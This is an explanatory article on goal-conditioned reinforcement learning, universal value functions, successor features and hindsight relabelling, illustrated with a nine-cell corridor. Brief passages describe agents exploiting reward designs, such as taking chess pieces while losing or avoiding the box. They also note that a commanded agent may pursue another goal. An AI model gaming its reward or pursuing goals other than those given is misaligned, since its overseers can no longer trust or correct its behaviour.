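# Goal-conditioned and temporally extended actions in reinforcement learning

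## The problem, and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect as much reward as it can. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach whichever goal someone gives it, instead of training a new agent for every goal. Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) explain in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's decisions then depend on the goal as well as the state, whereas in the standard setting they depend only on the state. A temporally extended action is a course of behaviour, such as walking to a door, that lasts many time steps but that the agent selects with a single decision. Hierarchical reinforcement learning studies agents that use such actions. Many of its methods combine the two ideas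 by having one part of the agent set goals for another part.

### What the agent learns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state s, which is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a single number. This move is called a transition, and its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and running out of battery during a search gives a reward of −3.

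A choice that lasts one time step is a primitive action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. A good policy maximises the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, each step of delay takes a tenth off what a reward is worth.

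The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. A state can pay nothing itself and still have a high value, because rewarding states lie just beyond it. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For an agent that always takes the best action, the condition reads

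V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)]

where E stands for the average over the transitions that may follow. Once the values are right, the agent needs no long foresight. It looks one step ahead and takes the action with the best result.

An agent that does not have the transition probabilities has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this after every step. The agent leaves s, receives r, arrives in s′, and shifts its old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

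V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Sutton and Barto illustrate the update with a commuter who expects to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes she is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. She can raise her original estimate towards 50 before she gets home. Researchers call this kind of update bootstrapping because its target contains another estimate, V(s′).

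Sutton and Barto illustrate the benefit of bootstrapping with eight short records. One record starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Averaging the observed outcomes gives A a value of 0, since no reward followed the only visit to A. Temporal-difference learning, run repeatedly over the records until its estimates settle, gives A a value of 3/4 (without discounting), because A led to B and six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward of 1. If the future depends only on the present state, the second estimate should predict new records better. The risk is that any error in the estimate for B carries over to the estimate for A.

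A function related to V, Q(s,a), gives the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, which Watkins published in 1989, updates Q(s,a) towards r plus the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns about the best policy while the agent follows another, such as one that sometimes moves at random to explore. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this on a grid where the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning found the values of the shortest route, even though random moves during training occasionally sent the agent over the edge. Sarsa, which learns about the policy the agent is following, settled on a longer, safer route and collected more reward during training.

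Off-policy learning also lets an agent learn from old data, which it collected under policies it no longer follows. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) that the training program samples repeatedly. Bista (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "learning from remembered transitions".

### A corridor of nine cells

Picture a corridor of nine cells, numbered 0 to 8. The agent moves one cell left or right at each step, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. One cell is the goal, g. Fix the value of the goal cell at 1, pay no other reward, and set the discount at 0.9. Each move that separates the agent from the goal then multiplies the value by 0.9, so the optimal value is 0.9 to the power of the distance:

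V(s,g) = 0.9^|s − g|

With the goal at cell 8, cell 7 has value 0.9, cell 6 has 0.81, and cell 0 has V(0,8) = 0.9⁸ = 0.430. Values rise towards the goal, so an agent that always steps to the neighbour with the higher value takes the shortest route. (Sutton and Barto's own convention gives the final state value 0 and pays the reward on the last move. That would divide every value outside the goal by 0.9 and change none of the agent's choices.)

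Now suppose that the values start at 0 everywhere except the goal, and a program applies the Bellman equation to every cell in turn. One pass over all the cells is a sweep. If each sweep uses only the values left by the sweep before, value moves back from the goal by one cell at a time:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
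| After 1 sweep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 1 |
| After 2 sweeps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| After 4 sweeps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| After 8 sweeps | 0.430 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |

Cell 0 gets its first non-zero value on the eighth sweep. Until then, an agent there has no reason to prefer right to left. *Explanation-Based Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich and Flann, 1997) describes reinforcement learning as a process that propagates information backward from the goal towards the start.

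How quickly the values spread depends on the order of the updates. A program that overwrites values as it goes, and works from cell 7 down to cell 0, needs a single sweep. But an agent that learns while it walks visits the cells in the opposite order. Suppose it walks straight from cell 0 to cell 8 and makes one temporal-difference update per step. With a step size of 1, the first trip changes only the value of cell 7, and the value of cell 0 doesn't change until the eighth trip. With a step size of one half, cell 0 has a value of about 0.002 after the eighth trip, far short of 0.430. A replay buffer reduces the walking needed, because the program can reuse the same eight transitions many times or process them in reverse order, but only after the agent has reached the goal at least once.

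### Two difficulties

Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. On that view, the reward fully defines the goal, and the values an agent learns apply only to that reward. Suppose the corridor agent was trained with cell 8 as the goal and someone now wants it in cell 0. Each move still leads where it did before, but the stored values all rise to the right, so an agent that acts on them walks away from its new goal until further training overwrites them. Dayan and Hinton made the same complaint in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), where they wrote that what a standard Q-learning system learned in a maze was "completely concentrated on a particular target".

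Separate tables would work in the corridor, where nine goals need nine tables of nine values. They would be impractical for a robot arm that could be sent to any point within its reach, and each table would still have to be learned from scratch. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines the many-goal problem by keeping the states, actions and transitions the same and replacing the single reward function with a family of them, one for each goal. What the agent has learned about the transitions therefore stays true when the goal changes, and retraining from scratch discards it.

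The other difficulty is the distance between a decision and the outcome it is judged by. This distance, counted in steps, is called the horizon, and in the corridor it is at most eight. If the corridor were longer and the goal were 200 moves away, the table would need 200 sweeps. The value at the start would fall below a billionth, so the designer would have to choose a discount much closer to 1 to keep that value from being negligible.

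The agent has to find the goal before any value can move back from it, and an untrained agent moves more or less at random. In the nine-cell corridor, an agent that picks left or right with equal chance needs 72 moves on average to get from cell 0 to cell 8. For a goal 200 moves away, the average is 40,200. The search takes far longer in layouts where a wrong move loses more progress. If every wrong move sent the agent back to cell 0, the average would be 510 moves in the nine-cell corridor and more than two million for a goal 20 moves away.

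These figures depend partly on how the designer sets up the problem. Earlier work had found that learning from scratch often takes exponentially many steps. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved that simply changing the task representation or the starting values can make such problems tractable. An agent that decides at every step can therefore still succeed over a long horizon, but the long horizon makes its success depend heavily on choices like these.

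Sutton and Barto point to a deeper cause of slowness in one-step methods, which is that the same time step fixes both how often the agent can change its action and how far each update carries value. A walking robot may need new motor commands many times a second to stay upright, but what it needs to learn about its route happens over seconds or minutes. People seem to work at several timescales. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that we move our muscles every few milliseconds while deciding what to have for lunch and planning the next step in a career. An agent with temporally extended actions could choose "go to the door" once and leave the details to a lower level. In the corridor, two four-cell moves would cover the same distance as eight primitive actions, so value would have to propagate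 across two decisions instead of eight.

Rewarding the agent for intermediate achievements can backfire. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. An intermediate goal helps only if reaching it leads to the final one, and a person or a learning procedure has to ensure that it does.

Longer actions also have drawbacks. An agent restricted to a fixed set of them may be unable to express the best policy. If the corridor agent could move only four cells at a time, it would never stop at cell 3. A poorly matched hierarchy can also slow learning down. Klissarov and colleagues call an agent "flat" if it chooses primitive actions directly, and they point out that primitive actions alone are always enough to express the best policy. A hierarchy therefore cannot raise the best performance possible in principle. It can only help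 the agent learn faster or from less experience, or reuse in one task what it learned in another.

### Where the ideas came from

Both lines of work go back to the early 1990s. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is at work, and reported good transfer of knowledge between goals and better results than Q-learning in a moderately large artificial domain. Dayan and Hinton's feudal system, in which managers set tasks for sub-managers, appeared the same year. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, also from 1993, combined the two lines by dividing the state space into a hierarchy, which made goal-reaching more efficient but paths slightly longer. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) then incorporated multi-step actions, which they called options, into the theory of Markov decision processes. Planning research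 had used similar ideas since the early 1970s. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators (UVFAs), single learned functions that estimate the value of any state for any goal. By 2016 researchers were training hierarchies with deep neural networks at both levels.

Each step in this work relies on earlier ones. A designer first needs a way to give the agent a goal as input, called the commanded goal, and to learn values for all goals together. Most early attempts will miss the goal, so the agent needs a way to learn from failures. It then needs a way to reach goals far beyond anything it has done in one attempt, often using only recorded data. The next step is to add multi-step actions, which means defining them precisely, finding useful ones without designing each by hand, and training one policy to set subgoals for another. Designers need a fair comparison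 with a flat agent to tell whether these additions were worth building. Similar questions arise for language models and other sequence models that take goals and carry out long tasks. An agent that accepts a commanded goal may still pursue something else, so its designers also need to check which goal explains its behaviour, predict what it will pursue in new situations, and change that when it is wrong.

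## Stating a goal and learning one value function for all goals

### Choosing the form of the goal

In the corridor a goal is a cell number, and the cell number is also the whole state, so a commanded goal leaves nothing open. Most environments give the designer a choice. Take a robot arm that has to move a cube across a table. Its state includes the position and orientation of the cube, the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the opening of the gripper. A designer can describe the desired outcome in several forms:

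| Form of goal | Example | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | Every joint angle, speed and cube coordinate | Which of these values matter |
| Features of a state | The cube's position | Everything else, such as whether the gripper still holds the cube |
| Predicate | "The cube is in the drawer" | Where in the drawer, and what else may change on the way |
| Set of states | All states with the cube within 4 cm of a point | Which of those states to end in |
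| Image | A photograph of the cube in place | Which parts of the picture matter, and anything out of view |
| Sentence | "Put the cube away" | Where "away" is, and how to test for success |

A full state is the easiest goal to produce, because any state in the agent's recorded experience can be used. But it is too strict, because an agent that puts the cube in the right place still fails if its elbow is bent differently. The usual remedy is a map from states to goals, m(s), that keeps only certain features, such as the cube's position. The agent then succeeds in every state where m(s) = g. Like a predicate, which is a yes-or-no test on a state, a feature goal defines a set of states that count as success.

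In some environments, a target state makes no sense as a goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting that generates a new world for every episode. The agent never sees the same observation twice, so the paper defines its goals as 512 predicates, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a skeleton. One state can satisfy many of these goals at once.

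An agent has more to learn in training when its goals are given as images or sentences. A photograph of the cube in place also shows the arm and the lighting, and the agent's learned representation determines which of these count toward reaching the goal. A sentence can mention only the cube, but someone still has to supply a test of success or examples from which to learn one.

A map from states to goals has a further drawback, which is that it fixes the meaning of success before training. An agent trained on cube positions cannot take a command about the gripper. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, made the choice of features part of the command. Their agent receives a reference state g together with a query q, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each state variable. A state s′ counts as success if it is close to g in the variables that the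 query marks with a 1:

(1/|q|) Σ qᵢ(s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

Here |q| is the number of ones and ε is a tolerance. A query of all ones recovers the full-state goal. During training the program draws queries at random, so the agent learns to meet many definitions of success from the same data.

The method was tested on OGBench, a benchmark of goal-reaching tasks for offline learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. All the agents used hindsight relabelling, which treats a state that appears in the recordings as if it had been the goal. Averaged over five learning algorithms and five object-moving tasks, agents trained on full-state goals passed the benchmark's test 24.5% of the time, while agents trained with random queries passed 55.0% of the time. Agents trained only on the variables that the test checks reached 60.6%, but each of them can take only one kind of goal. In two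 mazes where the state already consisted of what the test checks, the three methods scored within half a percentage point of one another, which is the expected result if irrelevant variables cause the gap on the object-moving tasks.

Random queries did not help everywhere. When the task was to steer a four-legged robot through a maze, success fell from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another. The team also gave a single trained agent seven different definitions of success, changing only the query:

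| What has to match | Full-state agent | Agent with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The agent accepts "cube position and rotation" as a goal like any other, but it reaches that goal less often than an agent without queries. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few suitable examples, or that training on many queries at once causes interference.

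### Arriving, arriving quickly and staying

These scores count an episode as a success if the agent satisfies the goal at any step, even if the cube slides out of place a moment later. A designer also has to decide whether satisfying the goal briefly is enough when defining the reward for training.

One common convention gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy is the fastest one. But if an accident can end the episode, the agent may get a higher return from the accident than from reaching the goal. For example, an agent six moves from its goal and one move from a pit would get −6 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. To prevent this, the designer has to add a penalty for the pit or keep giving −1 per step after the fall.

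The other common convention gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of arriving, however long it takes. Discounting makes earlier arrival worth more, so the agent may accept a higher risk of never arriving in exchange for a faster route. Suppose a safe route takes six moves, while a risky one takes two moves but has a 20% chance of never reaching the goal. The undiscounted values are 1 and 0.8, so the agent takes the safe route. With the corridor's discount of 0.9, the values are 0.53 and 0.65, so the agent takes the risky one.

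Neither convention rewards the agent for staying at the goal. To do that, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there and let the episode continue. In the corridor, this makes cell 8 a much better goal than cell 6, a difference that a reward for arrival alone would not capture. An agent in cell 8 can stay there by pushing against the end wall, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. An agent in cell 6 cannot stand still, so it can be there at most every other step, which is worth about 5.3.

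A goal in a continuous space also needs a tolerance. Suppose an untrained arm leaves the cube at a random point along a one-metre line, with every point equally likely. The chance that the cube lands within 4 cm of the target is 8%. For 1 mm the chance is 0.2%, and for the exact point it is zero, because the line contains infinitely many points. An agent rewarded only for exact arrival would never receive a reward. Adding dimensions lowers the chance further. In a cubic metre, the chance of landing within 4 cm of a given point is about 0.03%.

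The tolerance is part of the goal's definition. The formula above averages the errors, so a full-state query over 28 variables can count as met even when one variable is far off, if the other 27 match closely. Vélez García and colleagues set a separate limit for each part of the goal in their table of seven commands, such as 4 cm for the cube's position and 20 degrees for its rotation.

### One function of state and goal

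Once every goal g has its own reward, values need a second input. V(s,g) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it acts to reach g. Q(s,a,g) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the goal-conditioned version of the Q-learning update is

Q(s,a,g) ← Q(s,a,g) + α[r + γ′ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′,g) − Q(s,a,g)]

If s′ satisfies the goal, r is 1 and γ′ is 0, so nothing after arrival counts. Otherwise r is 0 and γ′ is the ordinary discount. (This convention pays on the last move. The corridor examples below keep V(g,g) = 1.)

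The goal changes only r and γ′, so a single recorded move can train the values for any goal, whichever one the agent was pursuing. A move from cell 5 to cell 6 reaches goal 6, gets closer to goals 7 and 8, and leads away from goals 0 to 4.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) uses this in an architecture of many small learners, called demons. Each demon learns one value function with its own policy, reward and stopping rule. All of them learn off-policy from the same stream of experience, so a demon can learn how soon the robot would hit a wall if it drove straight ahead, even while the robot is doing something else. But the demons are independent, so a demon for goal 7 contributes nothing to the demon for goal 6, and a goal without a demon has no values.

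In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the collection with a UVFA, one neural network that takes the goal as an input. They argued that goals often resemble one another as much as states do, so a network that can estimate values for unfamiliar states should also be able to estimate them for unfamiliar goals.

They compared two designs. The concatenated network joins the description of the state and the description of the goal into one long input and produces a value. The two-stream network processes them separately. One stream turns the state into a vector φ(s) of n numbers, the other turns the goal into a vector ψ(g) of the same length, and a simple function combines the two. The usual choice is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

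V(s,g) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(g)

If goals are states, the state and goal streams can share their first layers, so that what the network learns about a state also helps when that state is the goal. If travel between any two states takes equally long in both directions, the streams can be identical.

The two-stream design can also be trained faster by splitting the training into two steps. Schaul and colleagues first write the known values in a table with one row for each state and one column for each goal. For the corridor, this table would have nine rows and nine columns, with 0.9 to the power |s − g| in each position. They then factorise the table, which means finding a vector for each row and a vector for each column whose dot products come close to the entries. This first step uses no description of the states or goals. In the second step, they train one stream to produce the row vector from a description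 of the state and the other to produce the column vector from a description of the goal. On a small grid, training in two steps was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values. In slides on the same work, Schaul and colleagues report a speedup of between 10 and 100 times.

In most problems nobody knows the true values, but Horde can supply estimates for the table. Its demons learn values for a limited set of goals from experience, the program copies these into the table, and the network extends them to other goals. The network can instead learn directly from the update above, using its own estimates as targets, but Schaul and colleagues found that this tended to become unstable. They made it work by replacing the dot product with γ raised to the power of the distance between the two vectors, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. This formula gives the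 exact values in the corridor if each cell's vector is just its number.

### Goals left out of training

Most of the experiments used two kinds of grid. One has four rooms joined by doorways. The other, Lava World, has deadly squares, and its doors carry the agent to the next room. Policy quality was measured on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 1.

Very short vectors were enough to produce optimal behaviour. Lengthening them further made the values more accurate but did not improve the policy, because an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly. A network was then trained on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room Lava World. With vectors of seven numbers, it estimated the values for the other half well enough to produce useful behaviour.

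A harder test put all the training goals in three of the four rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. The network had seen states in the fourth room, but never as goals. The colour maps of its estimated values have roughly the right shape, but policy quality on the test goals was 24%, so about three-quarters of the gap between random and optimal behaviour remained.

Those networks learned from true values. In the tests where the agent had to learn from rewards, a network trained on the values of 12 demons in a three-room Lava World had slightly smaller errors on 25 new goals than on the original 12. For the video game Ms. Pacman, the researchers defined a goal for each pellet, trained 150 demons from the screen image, and trained a UVFA on only 29 of them. Its value maps for five other pellets resembled the demons' own, but the evidence that an agent could play well using the UVFA's values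 was preliminary and not quantified. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024), which extends the method to hierarchical agents, reports a similar result with 30 training pellets and 120 test pellets. When the original network learned from its own estimates, it generalised well if its training covered about a quarter of all state-goal pairs, though it never reached full policy quality.

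Even an imperfect estimate can be a good starting point. In one test, a network trained on other goals needed about 1,000 samples to perform well on new ones, while a network starting from scratch needed 100,000.

The corridor shows what these results depend on. Train on every goal except cell 6, and suppose that the network estimates the missing values by averaging those for goals 5 and 7. Then put a solid wall between cells 5 and 6, retrain on the same eight goals, and average again:

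| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value for goal 6, no wall | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| Estimate, no wall | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.660 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| True value for goal 6, wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| Estimate, wall | 0.295 | 0.328 | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.450 |

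Without the wall, the estimates are within 1% everywhere except at the goal, where the estimate is a tenth too low. Despite this error, an agent that steps to the neighbour with the better estimate reaches cell 6 from every starting point.

With the wall, cells 5 and 6 still have neighbouring numbers, but they are very different as goals. The values rise from cell 0 to cell 5, so an agent in cell 0 walks to cell 5 and pushes against the wall, although it cannot reach the goal. An agent in cell 7 is next to the goal, but the value is 0.450 on both sides, so it has no basis for choosing the correct side.

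*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) states that representing these values with a neural network implicitly assumes that a small change in the description of the task makes a small change in the values. A wall breaks this assumption when goals are described by cell numbers, because cells with similar numbers can be on opposite sides of the wall and have very different values. The designer could restore the assumption by adding the side of the wall to each goal's description, or by training on more goals near the wall, but both require knowing where the assumption fails.

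### Successor features

Borsa and colleagues combined UVFAs with another way of handling new tasks, which relies on what the agent knows about the consequences of its policies. It starts from a list of features, events that the agent can recognise, such as picking up a ball or entering a certain cell. A task is a list of weights w, which gives the reward for each event. The successor features ψ(s,a) of a policy are the discounted number of times the agent should expect each event if it takes action a and then follows that policy. (This ψ is unrelated to the goal vectors above.) The value of the policy on any task is then

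Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w

The agent can evaluate the policy on a new task without further learning. If it has several policies, it can evaluate all of them and take the action with the highest value under any of them. This rule, called generalised policy improvement, does at least as well as the best of the old policies from every state, provided the successor features are accurate.

Suppose the corridor agent has two policies, one that always moves right and one that always moves left, and the features are arrivals in each cell. Goal 6 gives cell 6 a weight of 1 and every other cell a weight of 0. From cell 3, the right-moving policy enters cell 6 on its third move, so its value is 0.9² = 0.81. The left-moving policy never gets there and has a value of 0, so the agent moves right. After the successor features are relearned with the wall in place, both policies correctly have a value of 0 from cell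 3, while the left-moving policy still has a positive value from cell 7. The method can handle the wall because it does not rely on goals with neighbouring numbers being similar. But it can only use policies the agent already has, so it would not help if neither policy passed through cell 6.

Borsa and colleagues trained one network to estimate the successor features of many policies, labelling each policy with the task z for which it is best. To act on a new task w, the agent chooses a set of candidate policies and applies the same rule. The method becomes a UVFA if the only candidate is the policy labelled w, and the older successor-feature method if the candidates are the policies for the training tasks. Their bound on the resulting loss has one term for the distance from the new task to the nearest candidate's task and another for errors in the estimated successor features. Adding a candidate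 can reduce the first term and increase the second.

Their main experiment put an agent in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent trained on four tasks, each of which rewarded collecting one kind of object. The researchers then tested it, without further learning, on new combinations, including some with penalties, which were absent from training. All the methods did fairly well, and the new network did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. Using the four training policies as candidates usually worked better than relying on the policy labelled for the new task. Adding that policy to the four sometimes made results worse, especially on tasks with penalties. When the network was trained on a wider range of policies, relying on the new task's policy worked almost as well as using the four training policies.

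In *Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ma, Ashley and colleagues also made successor features depend on the goal. They reported faster training on multiple tasks in a gridworld and two simulated control environments. Their system always evaluated a policy on the goal it was trained for, as Borsa and colleagues pointed out about an earlier version, so it did not use one goal's policy for another goal.

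Later work treats goal-reaching as one case of a broader problem. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) defines values with separate inputs for task and policy, and recovers the universal value function when the two match. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains that the designer still has to choose the features before training, and that the agent can handle only rewards that are weighted sums of them. Forward-backward representations avoid this limitation by learning two networks, F(s,a,z) and B(s′), whose dot product estimates how often a policy labelled z will visit each state s′, relative to how common that state is in the data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the advantage as learning the features and the successor features together. To turn a new reward into a label z, the agent averages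 B over recorded states, weighting each by its reward. If only a single state g is rewarded, z points in the direction of B(g), and the agent picks the action with the largest F(s,a,z)·B(g). This is close to the two-stream UVFA, which has one vector for the situation and one for the goal.

### Updating every goal from every transition

A recorded move carries information about every goal, but a UVFA handles one goal at a time, so learning about 512 goals from one move would require running the network 512 times. Most methods therefore train on only one or a few goals per move and discard the rest of the information.

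LEO (Learning Everything all at Once), a method from Matthews and colleagues, takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. For the corridor, it would output 18 values, covering nine goals and two actions. The program calculates the latest move's reward under every goal and updates the values for all the goals in one pass. To act on a command, the agent looks up the values for that goal. With 512 goals in Craftax, LEO was 34% slower than training on one goal per move. Copying each move once for every goal would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

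On the full game, LEO had a higher average success rate than methods that trained on one or a few goals. On a simpler version with 136 goals, it did worse than PPO, a standard algorithm that learned only about the commanded goal. LEO was also often worse on the full game's easy goals. The researchers' explanation is that the network processes the state without information about which goal matters, so it has to divide its capacity among all the goals.

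They therefore trained a LEO network and a goal-conditioned network side by side, with LEO as the teacher. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO. This helped with collecting coal, which the goal-conditioned network never learned to do alone. In the pair, the LEO network first learned a clumsy method from occasions when the agent had picked up coal while pursuing another goal. The agent could then collect coal on command often enough for the goal-conditioned network to learn from those successes, and that network became much better at the task than LEO. In another version, LEO guides a PPO agent through an extra training signal, and this had the best final results on both versions of the game. The agents still could not achieve many difficult goals. After a billion steps, the version with averaged values made a stone pickaxe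 on 87% of attempts but never made an iron one.

LEO needs a fixed, finite list of goals and a way to calculate the reward for each. In a continuous maze, Matthews and colleagues laid a grid over the floor and replaced each commanded point with the nearest grid point, which works only because the test accepts points within a tolerance. They note that a grid would not scale to goals with many dimensions. LEO also cannot estimate values for goals outside its list. In the corridor, every visit to cell 6 trains the network's output for that cell, and the wall causes no trouble, but the agent cannot be commanded to reach cell 6 if it was left off the list.

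## Learning from attempts that miss the goal

The corridor agent has a table with a value for every pair of cell and goal. V(g,g) is fixed at 1, and every other value starts at 0. The goal is cell 8, but the untrained agent wanders from cell 0 to cell 3 before its attempt ends. Its three updates all pass back 0, so the table doesn't change. If an attempt lasts eight moves, an agent that moves at random reaches cell 8 on average once in 256 attempts, and it learns nothing about that goal from the other 255.

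The odds of reaching the goal get worse as the number of dimensions grows. Blier and Ollivier found in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (2021) that a UVFA could no longer learn once their test environment had six dimensions.

### Hindsight experience replay

The walk to cell 3 missed cell 8, but it shows exactly how to reach cell 3. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this observation into a training method, usually shortened to HER. It works as follows:

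1. The program draws a starting state and a commanded goal g, and the agent acts on its current policy, with some random variation, until the episode ends.
2. The program stores each transition in the replay buffer, together with g and the reward under g.
3. For each transition, it chooses one or more substitute goals g′. The simplest choice is the goal that the final state achieved, m(s_T).
4. It recomputes the reward that the transition would have earned under g′, and stores another copy with g′ in place of g.
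5. It draws a random batch from the buffer, containing original and relabelled copies, and makes an ordinary off-policy update.

The substitution works because changing the goal changes the rewards but not the transitions. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, since the agent chose its actions for a different goal. HER also needs a reward function it can evaluate for any goal, and a map from each state to a goal that the state achieves. Both are easy to provide when the goal is a position, but when goals are sentences, the designer must supply a way to find a sentence that describes what the agent did.

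In the corridor, the program can relabel the failed walk with goal 3. If it then works backwards through the walk with a step size of 1, the targets are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for cell 2, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for cell 1, and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for cell 0. These are the correct values for goal 3, and the agent has them after one attempt.

The values for goal 8 are still 0. In a table they would stay at 0 until the agent reached cell 8, so HER depends on a network that applies what it learns about one goal to others. If moving right is good for goals 1, 2 and 3, the network may also estimate that it is good for goal 4. An agent that goes further right will end its attempts in higher-numbered cells, and those become the next substitute goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the first substitute goals are ones a random agent can reach, and later ones become harder as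 the agent improves.

### Bit-flipping and robot arms

Their first test used a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n moves to turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern. It receives a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, solved the task for up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 patterns. With HER, it easily solved the task for 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ patterns. A bonus for trying unfamiliar patterns would not have let DQN match this without HER, because no agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of the 50-bit patterns.

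The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and three tasks:

| Task | What the arm has to do | Success at the end of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Move a box to a point on the table with the gripper locked | Box within 7 cm |
| Sliding | Hit a puck so that it stops at a point out of reach | Puck within 20 cm |
| Pick-and-place | Lift a box to a point in the air | Box within 7 cm |

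The learning algorithm was DDPG, which extends Q-learning to continuous movements by training one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values. DDPG alone could not solve any of the tasks. With a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three tasks almost perfectly. In pick-and-place, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, which helped. The team later found that training also worked without this if some of the targets were on the table.

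Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a more informative reward based on the distance between the object and the target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with it. Some agents learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced their reward. HER helped even when every episode had the same commanded goal, though the agent learned faster when the goals varied.

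The team compared four sources of substitute goals: the final state of the episode, random states from later in the same episode, random states from anywhere in the episode, and random states from all of training so far. States from later in the episode worked best, with four or eight relabelled copies for each original, and were the only choice that nearly solved sliding. The worst results came from using states from all of training. Using more than eight copies also hurt results, because too little of the buffer then contained experience with the commanded goals.

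Finally, the team ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, which estimated the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in all five.

Later work qualified the comparison with DDPG. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) found that TD3, a refinement of DDPG, could learn to push accurately without HER if given roughly twice as much experience. Schroecker and Isbell concluded that the target area was fairly large. In the 2017 version, a circle with a radius of 7 cm covers about a sixth of the square that the goals came from, so even a random push will sometimes succeed. When they made the target area 100 times smaller, TD3 learned only with relabelling. HER therefore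 helps most when the agent would rarely hit the goal by accident.

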